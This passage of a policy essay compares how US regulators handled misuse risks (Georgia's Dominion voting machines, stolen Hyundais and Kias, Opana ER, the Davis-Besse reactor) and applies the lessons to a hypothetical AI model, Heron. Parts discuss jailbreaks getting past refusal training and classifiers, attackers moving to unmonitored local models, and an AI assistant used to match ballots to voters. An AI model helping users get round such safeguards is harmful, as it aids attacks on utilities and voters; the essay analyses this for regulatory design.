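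Halderman called MITRE's assumption "ridiculous" in light of the breach, and more than 25 security experts signed a letter asking MITRE to retract the report. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Halderman was the plaintiffs' expert and MITRE was working for Dominion. Halderman overstates the conflict when he says MITRE contradicted CISA, because CISA agreed that good controls could stop the attacks. But he is right on the main point, that nobody should expect perfect protection in 159 counties. If each county had a 99 percent chance of keeping its equipment secure, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 20 percent (0.99^159 ≈ 0.20).

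An estimate of exposure depends on the controls it assumes, so anyone who relies on one should ask who checked those controls. In Georgia, the state had written the rules and MITRE had read them, but the breach was discovered only through a lawsuit. A proper check would have meant visiting county offices unannounced, trying the doors and comparing the seals with the records. It need not have been expensive. If one county in ten had a serious lapse, visits to 30 counties chosen at random would find at least one of them more than 95 percent of the time.

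A developer that restricts a model to selected customers can argue that a vulnerability is less serious because few people can reach it. Anthropic could hardly argue this about Fable 5, which was a public service. If Larch sold Heron only to its forty utilities, it could make the argument, but the water ministry should ask who had tested the security of the utilities' logins.

### An estimate that went out of date

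Exposure can also grow while the machines stay the same. In 2022 Halderman and his students found a separate flaw in Dominion's ballot scanners that lets someone put shuffled ballot records back in the order people voted. Combined with other public records, this can show how a particular person voted, though it can't change a vote. State officials mostly dismissed it as too convoluted to exploit.

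In 2026 Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, gave the published research to an AI assistant that anyone can use and, with fair certainty, identified how more than 2,200 people in two counties had voted in the May primaries. The officials had been relying on attackers to lack the skill that the AI assistant supplied. Fortune's *It’s really embarrassing that this is still a possibility* (2026) reports that many other places with the same equipment had already installed an update that fixes the flaw.

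Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office said that matching voters to ballots still involved a fair amount of guessing. The office told counties to withhold some of the records Springer had used, which Sterling said should make the matching impossible. He may be right, but this is another control that works only if the counties apply it, and somebody should check that they do.

### Why Georgia put off the update

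Dominion reported to CISA that later versions of its software fixed the nine vulnerabilities. The federal commission certified the new version, 5.17, in March 2023. Halderman and Springall never had access to it, so they couldn't confirm that the fixes work.

Raffensperger's office said that installing version 5.17 before the 2024 presidential election was impractical and that it would wait until afterward. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Raffensperger also said Halderman had found the flaws only because of his unique access to the system, and that security procedures would defeat a real attack. Halderman replied that testers routinely get passwords and that an attacker could bypass the passwords anyway.

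Instead of the update, the state promised "health checks" to verify that nobody had altered the software. These checks rely partly on the machine's report about itself, and one of the nine vulnerabilities CISA listed is that malicious software can fake that report.

Officials had better arguments about timing and money. They estimated that sending technicians to tens of thousands of machines would cost $15 million, or roughly $400 a machine. Hurried updates are also risky. Halderman himself says that an update Georgia installed in October 2020, just before the presidential election, made the machines easier to attack. That risk is a good reason not to change the software in the last months before a vote, but it doesn't explain why the state didn't update the machines in 2025. Raffensperger's office offered legislators the $15 million update that year, but they didn't fund it, and the office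 didn't ask for the money in 2026. By August 2026, its lawyer was telling the State Election Board that it was too late to update the machines for November because counties were already preparing ballots.

### How the dispute ended

Judge Amy Totenberg dismissed the lawsuit on 31 March 2025. She found that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the system stopped them from voting or kept their votes from counting, so she could not consider the merits, according to ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting*. Raffensperger called the ruling a "resounding vindication" in a statement from the Georgia Secretary of State (2025), but it didn't vindicate the machines. The public broadcaster GPB reports that Totenberg still had substantial concerns about the system and credited the plaintiffs with helping to expose the Coffee County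 breach.

The dispute then moved to the State Election Board, which has a Republican majority and often sides with Trump. In a split vote reported on 1 October 2026, the board told the secretary of state to install the update, which Dominion's successor was offering for free, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026). The board's director also asked the Trump administration to examine the machines. Groves (2026) reports in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* that a spokesman for Raffensperger accused the board of trying to cause last-minute chaos.

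Georgia used its existing voting system in November. State law will ban counting votes by QR code from January 2028, and a committee is due to recommend requirements for a replacement by the end of January 2027. The state may therefore retire the machines without ever installing the security fixes.

### A real weakness and an unaltered count

Trump and his allies have claimed since 2020 that Dominion machines switched or deleted votes. No evidence in this dispute shows that anyone used the flaws to alter an election. CISA and MITRE said they had no evidence of it, and Halderman said his findings contained none. The machine he tested held no data from past elections, so his work could show that an attack was possible but not whether one had happened.

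The paper ballots are better evidence. Georgia recounted all its 2020 presidential votes by hand. A hand count relies on the text, so large-scale tampering with QR codes would have shown up. After the November 2026 election, an audit of 1,155 contests found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). Only 14 of the discrepancies involved ballots from the touchscreen machines.

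Neither count could detect an attack that also changed the text. But the 2026 audit covered far more than one contest every two years, the practice Halderman had criticised, so MITRE's premise about audits is sounder now than when MITRE relied on it. The software flaws remain, and they were reason enough for the board to demand an update, whatever its members believe about the 2020 election.

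## Car theft and opioid abuse: whether misuse counts against a product

Tampering with a voting machine is a crime, but CISA still treated the flaws in Georgia's machines as something to repair. Two other American agencies reached opposite conclusions about whether harm from misuse counts against a product. In 2017 the FDA asked a company to stop selling an opioid painkiller because people were injecting it. In 2023 the road-safety agency, NHTSA, declined to seek a recall of cars that teenagers were stealing and crashing, partly because the danger came from thieves.

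### Cars that were easy to steal

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless the right electronic key is present. Between 2011 and 2022, Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without one. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) says that nearly all other new cars then had one as standard, as did the same Hyundai and Kia models in Canada and Europe.

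In late 2020, people in Milwaukee began posting videos that taught others how to steal Hyundais and Kias without immobilisers. Citing an institute that tracks insurance claims, Kane, Liberman and Black (2024) report in *NHTSA’s (Not/Can’t Be) On It* that theft claims for these cars rose from 1 per 1,000 in the first half of 2020 to 11.2 per 1,000 in the first half of 2023, while the rate for other makes stayed flat. Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that the two makes accounted for 41 percent of its car thefts in 2022 but only 7 percent of its vehicles. If that is right, thieves there took Hyundais and Kias at about nine times the rate of other cars.

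People also died because of the thefts. In February 2023, NHTSA's *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft* attributed at least 14 reported crashes and eight deaths to the trend. The real numbers were probably higher, because no official body seems to have been counting. Kane and colleagues list at least seven more deaths from the first six weeks of 2024. Several of the dead were teenagers in the stolen cars, and one was a man driving another vehicle.

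### NHTSA's answer to the states

On 20 April 2023, 18 state attorneys general asked NHTSA to order a recall of the cars. They argued that weak ignitions and the lack of immobilisers made the cars unsafe as well as easy to steal. Both companies replied that their vehicles met federal standards, and Kia said a recall was therefore unnecessary, according to Fortune (2023).

NHTSA rejected the states' request on 5 June. Hyundai and Kia's *Supplemental Submission Re* (2023), a court filing, quotes its letter at length. NHTSA wrote that it had not, "at this time", found a safety defect or a breach of a federal standard. It noted that the relevant standard, number 114, does not require an immobiliser, and that the standard's test "does not contemplate actions taken by criminal actors". It attributed the risk to "unsafe use of a motor vehicle by an unauthorized person" who had first damaged the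 car.

Lawyers call this last point intervening criminal conduct, meaning that someone else's crime comes between the product and the harm, so responsibility passes to the criminal. The carmakers used the word "intervening" in court, and NHTSA made much the same point without it. In January 2024 the agency said more bluntly to a television station in Austin that the matter "involves intentional criminal conduct under the purview of law enforcement authorities".

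NHTSA was right that no federal rule required an immobiliser. When the government wrote standard 114 in 1968, it left the choice of device to manufacturers so as not to discourage invention. But the standard does require a car to prevent "normal activation" of its engine without the key. Safety Research & Strategies (2023), a firm that petitioned NHTSA to tighten the rule, says an agency spokesperson blamed the lack of stronger action on the fact that the standard "does not define normal activation". If that was the real reason, NHTSA held back because it doubted that it could enforce the rule, not necessarily because it believed the companies had obeyed it.

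The point about the test is weaker. Testers take out the key and try to start the car, so passing shows very little about how well the car resists a thief. Kane and colleagues, who write for the firm behind the petition, add that NHTSA's instructions let its laboratories depart from the usual procedure if the test stays consistent with the standard. Passing also doesn't rule out a defect, since NHTSA treats a defect and a breach of a standard as separate grounds for a recall.

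The argument about criminals fits badly with the standard's stated purpose, which is to reduce crashes resulting from theft. Kane and colleagues were hardly neutral, but the text supports their objection that the government wrote the standard precisely to deal with intentional criminal conduct. An ignition lock is meant to stop thieves, so one that works only when nobody tries to steal the car is of little use.

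NHTSA had treated the Jeep differently. It asked for a recall after a demonstration that hurt nobody, even though a stranger who hacked a Jeep on the highway would also have been a criminal. By the factors in the agency's 2016 draft guidance, such as expertise and public knowledge, the Hyundai and Kia weakness was worse, because teenagers could exploit it after watching a video. As the phrase "unsafe use" suggests, NHTSA may have seen a difference in how the harm comes about. A hacker makes the car dangerous to its own driver, whereas a stolen Kia works normally and the thief drives it badly. That difference is real, but it doesn't account for the crashes that standard 114 exists to reduce.

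After NHTSA refused their recall request, six of the attorneys general repeated it in a letter to the court handling the owners' lawsuits, without mentioning the refusal. The states were still alleging that the cars broke federal safety standards when they settled with the companies in 2025, although NHTSA had said it had found no such violation.

### Repairs without a recall

Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update early in 2023. By late September, dealers had installed it on 880,929 Hyundais and 755,710 Kias, or 23 and 24 percent of the eligible cars. Hyundai also gave a rate of 45 percent, adjusted for cars that owners had scrapped or no longer registered. In its table, the company got this figure by adding those 835,068 cars to the ones with the update. Excluding them entirely gives about 30 percent (880,929 ÷ 2,969,599 ≈ 0.30).

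Fiat Chrysler had repaired about 75 percent of its recalled vehicles nine months after the Jeep hack. The comparison with Hyundai and Kia is a little unfair, because many of their cars were older and the companies released the update in stages. But a recall would have formally required them to notify owners and report progress, which could have helped get more cars updated.

It is also unclear how well the update worked. The companies said an outside expert had confirmed that it was effective. Owners told reporters that thieves had stolen their cars after the update, and a Kia manager explained that it works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob. The states alleged that thieves easily bypassed it. In 2024, according to the California Attorney General, Hyundai and Kia models were still the first, second and fifth most stolen in the country.

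Cities sued Hyundai and Kia over the cost of the thefts. The companies' *Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Governmental Entities Complaint* (2023) called the thieves' acts "unforeseeable superseding causes", meaning that the crimes broke the causal link between the cars' design and the cities' losses. A federal district court let the negligence and public nuisance claims go ahead that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Face US Cities’ Claims Cars Are Easy to Steal* (2023).

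In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed about the negligence claims under Wisconsin and Ohio law. In Wisconsin, everyone has a duty to protect others from foreseeable harm. For the Ohio claims, the judges relied on a 2002 case in which Cincinnati accused gun makers of failing to ensure that their products were safe for their "intended and foreseeable use". The judges had to assume that the cities' allegations were true, so they did not decide whether the carmakers had been negligent.

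Judge Bridget Bade dissented. She argued that standard 114 is meant to let manufacturers choose their anti-theft device, so a state cannot use negligence law to require immobilisers. Her objection is about who sets the rule and does not depend on thieves being to blame. In *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025), the New York Court of Appeals agreed to decide whether the companies owed the cities a duty of care under New York law. It was still accepting outside briefs in March 2026.

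In December 2025, 36 attorneys general, including California's, announced a settlement with Hyundai and Kia. Subject to court approval, the companies agreed to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States and to offer owners a free physical anti-theft part. They also agreed to pay the states $4.5 million and up to $4.5 million more to owners whose cars thieves had damaged. The second sum would cover only 2,250 owners at $2,000 each, though a separate private settlement also compensates owners. The states got a repair much like the one a recall might have brought, two and a half years after NHTSA's refusal.

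### The painkiller that people began to inject

Opana ER is a slow-release opioid that the FDA approved in 2006 for patients who need pain relief around the clock. In 2012 its maker, Endo Pharmaceuticals, replaced it with a version that was supposed to be harder to snort or inject. The new version met the standard for approval, but the FDA was not convinced that it would meaningfully reduce abuse and refused to let Endo label it abuse-deterrent.

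Abuse then moved from snorting to injection, according to data the FDA (2017) reviewed. The agency linked injection to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C, and to cases of thrombotic microangiopathy, a disorder in which clots form in small blood vessels. It gave no case counts in its announcement.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the new pill caused the shift, because some people who abused the drug might have started injecting anyway. The FDA could act without settling this, because it only had to decide whether the version on sale was doing more harm than good. In March 2017 its outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks.

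On 8 June the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug and said it would move to cancel the approval if the company refused. The agency had never before tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Requests to withdraw any drug over safety or effectiveness are fairly rare (Brennan, 2017, *FDA Calls to Remove Endo Opioid From US Market*). The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said the agency would weigh both a drug's risks to its intended patients and "its potential for misuse and abuse".

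Endo first said it was reviewing the request and its options (Medical Xpress, *FDA asks maker of opioid painkiller opana ER to pull drug*, 2017). It maintained that the drug was safe and effective when used as intended. On 6 July it agreed to withdraw the drug anyway and said it expected to take a financial charge (Brennan, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*, 2017).

The FDA had not claimed that the drug harmed patients who took it as prescribed, so Endo's defence could be true without answering the FDA's concern. Those patients lost a treatment because other people misused it. The FDA did not say in its announcement how many such patients there were or how well other painkillers would suit them, so it is hard to judge from that document how much the withdrawal harmed them.

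### Why the agencies disagreed

| | Hyundai and Kia, 2023 | Opana ER, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Does the car have a safety defect or break a federal standard? | Do the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, including the risks from abuse? |
| Known harm | At least 14 crashes and eight deaths by February 2023 | An outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C, and cases of a blood disorder |
| How people were hurt | Thieves drove recklessly | People injected a drug meant to be swallowed |
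| What the agency did | Declined to seek a recall | Asked the maker to withdraw the drug |

The difference comes mostly from the legal question each agency had to answer. An agency looking for a defect has to find something wrong with the car, which encourages it to separate the harm the car causes from the harm a thief causes. The FDA was weighing the effects of selling a drug, so it counted infections from shared needles as well as patients' relief from pain, whoever was to blame for the infections.

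The evidence of harm explains much less. NHTSA had counted eight deaths and did not tell the states that this was too few. The choices of the people involved don't explain the result either. People who inject a painkiller risk their own health, although addiction makes that choice less free and HIV can spread to others. The man who died in Indianapolis when a fleeing thief hit his vehicle had made no such choice. If someone else's wrongdoing excuses the manufacturer, it should have helped Endo at least as much as Kia.

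The contrast is stranger because NHTSA declined to take the milder step, for which an agency normally needs less evidence. A recall would have left people with their cars, while the FDA's request took a drug away from patients. NHTSA could argue that a recall would have added little because a free update was already on its way. That argument looked weak by September, when fewer than a third of eligible Hyundais had been updated on any fair count. The FDA had no repair to wait for, since Endo's new version of the pill was itself supposed to be the repair.

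### Does a maker answer only for intended use?

The carmakers and Endo both relied on the idea that a company is responsible only for what happens when people use its product properly. The idea is attractive because a knife maker can't supervise its customers, and few people would want it to pay for a stabbing.

Business groups have defended a version of this in the Hyundai case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies urged the Ninth Circuit not to create a duty to guard against other people's crimes "based solely on foreseeability". *Amicus Brief* (Shapiro, Burrus and Ketcham, 2026) describes a filing in support of the carmakers in New York. The Chamber has a point, because nearly all misuse is foreseeable. Every hammer maker knows that someone will use a hammer to break a shop window, and it would be hard to sell hammers if that knowledge were enough to make the company liable.

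But the carmakers' principle does not excuse failures in a product designed to resist misuse. If children can open a childproof cap, its maker cannot defend it by saying that they were not supposed to. Similarly, an ignition lock is intended to resist thieves, so even on their own principle carmakers should answer for how well it does so.

Foreseeability is therefore not enough on its own. It also helps to ask whether the maker had a practical way to prevent the misuse. A knife that could not stab anyone would be less useful as a knife, but Hyundai and Kia were already fitting immobilisers to the same models abroad. A second question is whether the product makes the misuse easier than the alternatives do. One brand of hammer is no more useful to a burglar than another, but thieves plainly found these cars easier to steal than other makes, and the FDA worried that the new Opana had changed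 abuse for the worse.

The carmakers had a fair argument about timing. They said the wave of thefts was unprecedented, and that some of the social media platforms did not exist when they made many of the cars. That may well excuse the design of a 2011 car, but it is a weaker excuse for a car they sold in 2021, after the thefts in Milwaukee had begun. The companies themselves made immobilisers standard late that year.

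### Products whose safeguards exist to stop misuse

Refusal training and a classifier are meant to prevent misuse of Larch's model Heron, as an ignition lock is meant to prevent car theft. If an attacker got past them and cut off a town's water, Larch could give all the same reasons NHTSA gave. It could say that no rule required a particular classifier, that Heron had passed the official test, and that a criminal had caused the damage.

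The last of these would excuse every failure of the safeguards, since safeguards exist only because some users are hostile. Larch also couldn't call the attack unforeseeable, since AI developers expect jailbreaks. Whether the claim about the test holds depends on what the test included. If the water ministry's testers had asked for the flaws only in plain words, Heron could pass by refusing and still help anyone who rephrased the question. Such a test has to include users who are trying to get around the safeguards.

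Under the FDA's approach, the ministry would count the harm from misuse against Heron even if all its honest customers were happy with it. It would also count the benefits, which could be large because finding flaws is a dual-use skill that the utilities need for their own defence. This approach seems better for a product like Heron because nobody has to decide whether a jailbreak is Larch's fault before dealing with the damage.

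The Opana case supports the order against Fable 5 less than it might appear to. The FDA was acting on abuse that had already happened, and it could draw on five years of experience with the new pill, an outbreak of disease and a recorded vote by outside experts. Lutnick's letter cited only a risk of misuse and gave no facts to support it. To rely on the Opana case, an official would need evidence that people were misusing the model, or at least good reason to think they would gain something by misusing it.

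Opana is also awkward for developers, because it shows that a safeguard can change how people misuse a product without reducing the harm. Suppose Larch's new classifier blocks 99 percent of requests for pump flaws, and the attackers move to a free model that runs on their own computers. The block rate would look excellent, but neither Larch nor anyone else could monitor those people or close their accounts any longer. The FDA judged the new pill by what people did after it was introduced, and the ministry would need to judge the classifier the same way.

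The ministry could also follow the FDA's earlier decision to approve the new pill but not let Endo call it abuse-deterrent. It would let Larch keep selling Heron, but would not let it advertise the classifier as protection against attackers until Larch had data showing that attacks had fallen.

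## How the US nuclear regulator settles disputes over severity

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has to judge how serious a fault is before it causes a meltdown, whereas the FDA could wait to see what the new Opana did. Schaefer (2002) reports in *Regulating the NRC* that safety was the agency's main focus from its start in 1975, because critics had attacked its predecessor for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. Since 2000 the NRC has graded faults by a written procedure that lets plant operators dispute the grade. But in 2001 it gave way to an operator in a dispute that the procedure didn't cover, and the plant turned out to be in far worse condition than either side had thought.

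### Cracks at similar reactors

The plant was FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse, on Lake Erie in Ohio. The plant's reactor sits in a steel vessel of hot water under high pressure. The vessel has a steel lid six inches thick, called the vessel head, and tubes called nozzles pass through it to guide the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which can corrode the lid if it leaks out and stays wet.

Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four other reactors. The NRC worried only a little about cracks along the length of a nozzle, because a leak would normally show long before anything broke. A crack around the nozzle was more dangerous, because the nozzle could snap off and let the cooling water escape. The NRC's Inspector General gave this account in a December 2002 report, which Arora (2013) reprints in *Davis-Besse*.

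In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required shutting the reactor down. The date had no scientific basis, and NRC staff chose it to give operators five months to arrange the work. By November ten of the 12 had inspected or agreed to. The NRC gave another a 19-day extension because it had already been shut for part of the year, which left Davis-Besse as the only unresolved case.

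### What each side inferred from the lack of known damage

Nobody had found a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse, and FirstEnergy treated this as evidence that the plant was safe. It cited its inspections of 1996, 1998 and 2000, sent the NRC photographs from them, and asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown on 31 March 2002. It also argued that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might affect the winter electricity supply, and would expose inspectors to more radiation.

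The NRC's staff thought the photographs were too poor to prove anything, so they reasoned from similar plants. Davis-Besse was one of seven working reactors by the same manufacturer. Operators had inspected the other six and found cracks in all of them, including the more dangerous kind in three. On 19 November the NRC told FirstEnergy there was a "more than reasonable likelihood" that Davis-Besse had cracks too, which understated the chance. If nothing else set Davis-Besse apart from the other six, the chance was 7 in 8 by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb in probability. By the same rule, the chance that it had the more dangerous cracks was about 1 in 2.

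No damage was known, mostly because people had not looked closely. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. Another sign was boric acid, which clogged the plant's radiation monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. Workers cleaned it off the air coolers 28 times in under three years and came to treat this as routine maintenance. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, and said he would not have thought the rust significant at the time. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

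### The shutdown order that the NRC never issued

In mid-November the head of the NRC's reactor office forwarded a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down by 31 December. He wrote in his covering memorandum that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run beyond that date without the inspection. The NRC had closed a working plant by order only once, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep.

Davis-Besse's licence prohibited any leak from the reactor vessel, but GAO reports that the NRC thought it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground. It could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting the vessel. The staff therefore based the draft order on a potentially hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such an order, so they used guidance on licence changes, which sets out five safety principles. In September they had concluded that Davis-Besse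 did not meet four of them.

At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002. Until then it would run the reactor slightly cooler and assign someone to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke. One NRC official described the measures as "window dressing". The staff thought the assigned operator would reduce the risk, but learned after the decision that this person would have other duties. The NRC accepted the offer within days. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account, points out that the staff had taken much longer to decide that the plant should close.

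The NRC also had an estimate of the risk. It put the frequency of a nozzle breaking and releasing coolant at 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year,

or about 1 in 18,500. The NRC's later written assessment put the added risk for the seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000, although simple proportion gives a figure nearer 1 in 140,000, and officials afterwards denied having used that number. Under the guidance on licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year. The estimate for Davis-Besse was more than five times that. Officials defended it on the grounds that the risk would last only seven weeks and that they had temporarily allowed much higher risks elsewhere.

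### The hole in the lid

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked nozzles, roughly what the NRC staff had predicted. On 7 March they also found a hole the size of a pineapple. Leaking acid had eaten through the carbon steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding in the water. The lining, which was not designed to do this, had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

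In May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the lid would have lasted 2 to 13 months after 16 February. At the lower end, running the plant until FirstEnergy's original date of 31 March would have left about two weeks to spare. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the company about $640 million.

### What later reviews said about the decision

The Inspector General found that the delay was due "in large part" to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC appeared to have demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before acting. The head of the reactor office had told the investigators that he never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it.

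The commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that waiting until 16 February posed no significant safety concern. He wrote that the August request had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and that no senior official remembered the office head raising such doubts. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge a decision about cracks by a hole that nobody knew about at the time. He conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's measures better.

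Meserve's point about hindsight is fair, since the staff were right about the cracks. But they were deciding when to inspect, and an inspection can reveal problems nobody predicted. The risk estimate left out that possibility because it covered only the chance that cracked nozzles would break. GAO's consultants also thought the NRC should have anticipated corrosion, because it had already happened at French plants. The staff were less united than Meserve suggests. Some were uneasy about letting the plant run, although none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off.

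GAO said it could not tell whether the decision was wrong, because the NRC had kept no record of key meetings and sent FirstEnergy its written assessment a year late. GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant, and the NRC replied that its existing guidance was enough. In a letter about the draft report, the NRC (2004) also complained that GAO's account was not balanced. GAO's criticism of the missing records is probably the most useful for other regulators, because they could keep proper records without knowing more about the hazard.

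### How the NRC grades a finding

The NRC's grading procedure, the Significance Determination Process, already existed in 2001. But it grades problems that have come to light, and FirstEnergy and the NRC were arguing over when to inspect. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the current manual, took effect in May 2026. It sets out roughly these steps:

1. An inspector identifies something the operator did badly, such as writing an inadequate maintenance procedure. A broken pump is not a finding in itself. If no failing by the operator caused the fault, the NRC deals with it in other ways.
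2. The inspector screens out minor problems and those that clearly pose very little risk.
3. For the rest, the NRC estimates how much the failing raised the yearly chance of core damage above the plant's normal level. A panel of officials then chooses a preliminary colour.
4. The operator receives the reasons and can reply in writing or at a public conference.
5. The NRC considers the reply and issues a final colour, with its reasons. It aims to do so within 255 days of identifying the problem.
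6. The operator may appeal.

| Colour | NRC's description | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low significance | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A second set of thresholds, for a large early release of radioactive material, is ten times stricter. The rating also depends on how long the fault lasted, so one that would add 4 in 100,000 to the risk over a full year adds 1 in 100,000 over three months. The NRC uses the colour to help decide how closely to supervise the plant afterwards, but even a red finding doesn't by itself shut it down.

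The NRC (2011) edition described yellow as "substantial" significance and the current edition calls it "moderate", but the numerical thresholds are the same.

The NRC can rate an event above green even if nobody was harmed. In one letter to an operator, it noted that an event had "no actual safety consequence" because staff restored cooling in time. It still gave the event a preliminary rating above green because the risk of core damage had risen in the meantime.

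### A yellow finding that became white

On 2 November 2022, staff at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina were running a 24-hour test of an emergency diesel generator when a fuel pipe began to leak. These generators power the plant if it loses electricity from the grid. A crack had spread 140 degrees around the pipe, and engineers concluded that the generator would probably not have lasted the 24 hours.

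The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), a letter and inspection report dated 4 October, describes similar cracks in 2003, 2014 and 2020. Each time, the plant had replaced the cracked part without fixing the weakness in the design. The NRC found that the plant had failed to learn from the earlier cracks.

The NRC's analyst based the risk estimate on the 162 days the generator was vulnerable. Most of the added risk came from chains of events in which a fire affected the outside power supply, the second generator was also unavailable, and operators lost control of a backup pump once its batteries ran down. The panel chose yellow, a rare grade. The nuclear watchdog David Lochbaum has counted only seven yellow findings since 2009, according to the American Nuclear Society.

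The letter gave the plant's operator, Dominion Energy, 10 days to say whether it would respond and 40 days to do so. If Dominion did neither, it would lose its right to appeal. Carr (2023), the head of Dominion's nuclear business, sent risk information that the panel did not have when it chose yellow. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2023) scheduled a two-hour conference for the two sides to discuss the finding on 13 November, the fortieth day after the letter.

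On 28 December the NRC announced that the final colour was white. AP's *South Carolina Nuclear Plant's Cracked Pipes Get Downgraded Warning From Nuclear Officials* reports that Dominion had shown the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency. That presumably mattered because it would give staff time to restore power from another source. The NRC (2023) still faulted Dominion for not changing its maintenance or design. It could reduce the severity and still blame Dominion only because the procedure treats the two as separate questions.

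Dominion could also have appealed the white finding. ANS's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*, about a later case at the same plant, gives the time limit as 30 days from the final decision.

### Criticisms of the procedure

The grading process is slow. At V.C. Summer, 421 days passed between the leak and the final colour, whereas the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days in all. According to the manual's revision history, complexity, missing tools, lack of expertise and high significance can all cause delay, so the most serious findings may take longest. The delay did little harm in Dominion's case because the company had replaced the cracked pipe and repeated the test without waiting for a colour. Slow grading is much more dangerous when the repair, or even the inspection, has to wait for it.

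The risk figures can also look more exact than they are. The NRC staff did not calculate the uncertainty in their Davis-Besse estimate, and GAO's consultants thought it would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. The choice of period can also change the rating. On the scale above, the figure of 1 in 18,500 per year would be yellow, but the NRC's figure for the seven weeks, 1 in 200,000, would be white. According to a news report that Arora includes, Gregory Jaczko, a former NRC chairman, said in 2013 that the usual risk analysis is "not very useful", because most of the time nothing goes wrong and the one failure nobody predicted can be enormous.

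Each colour band is ten times wider than the one below, so the bands tolerate modest errors. They can't correct for a hazard that the model leaves out, as the NRC's estimate left out corrosion. The manual tells officials to consider other evidence alongside the estimate, which helps. But GAO found that in the Davis-Besse case, NRC officials had no rule for how much weight to give the estimate. Some relied largely on it, and one ignored it.

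The NRC and the operators also have unequal resources. An operator typically writes several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, and GAO found that inspectors had time to follow up only some of them. The regional office responsible for Davis-Besse had unfilled posts. An operator can pay for further engineering work when it disagrees with a colour. The manual lets only the operator appeal, so neighbours who think a white finding should be yellow can watch the conference but can't contest the result. White may well have been the right colour for V.C. Summer, but the procedure makes it easier for operators to get a grade lowered than for anyone else to get one raised.

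### What would work without decades of failure data

The numerical thresholds would not transfer to AI. There have been few core meltdowns, so the NRC's models estimate the risk by combining equipment failure rates, drawn from decades of running reactors, with the chances of human error. Nobody has comparable rates for how often a jailbreak leads to an attack. If the water ministry claimed that a jailbreak of Heron had added 1 in 100,000 to a town's yearly chance of losing its water, the figure would be a guess. The existing jailbreak scores sensibly avoid probabilities. They also lack a steady baseline like the NRC's, which is the same plant in normal condition.

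The NRC has an alternative method for findings whose significance is hard to estimate with the available tools, according to its *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019). Under the NRC's instructions, officials first narrow down the possible colours and consider how far the failing weakened the plant's layers of protection and its safety margins. The ministry could similarly rule out the top grade if the jailbroken Heron did no better than a free scanner, and the bottom grade if Heron found serious flaws that no other available tool could find.

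Most of the procedure's other features work without failure data. The ministry could give Larch written reasons, including which task the jailbroken Heron had completed and which other tools it had tried. It could set a short deadline for a reply, perhaps five days, and require Larch to block questions about pump controllers in the meantime. It could then publish its final decision with an answer to Larch's main points. Anthropic had no such procedure to rely on in June 2026.

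The ministry would also need its own analysts, with access to Heron. Without them, a right of reply would mainly help the side that knows more, usually Larch. Analysts alone wouldn't be enough, though. The NRC's analysts correctly predicted the cracks at Davis-Besse, but the agency had no settled rule for acting on a strong suspicion. The ministry should decide in advance how much evidence justifies a temporary restriction, especially when the only way to get proof is an inspection that the developer wants to delay.

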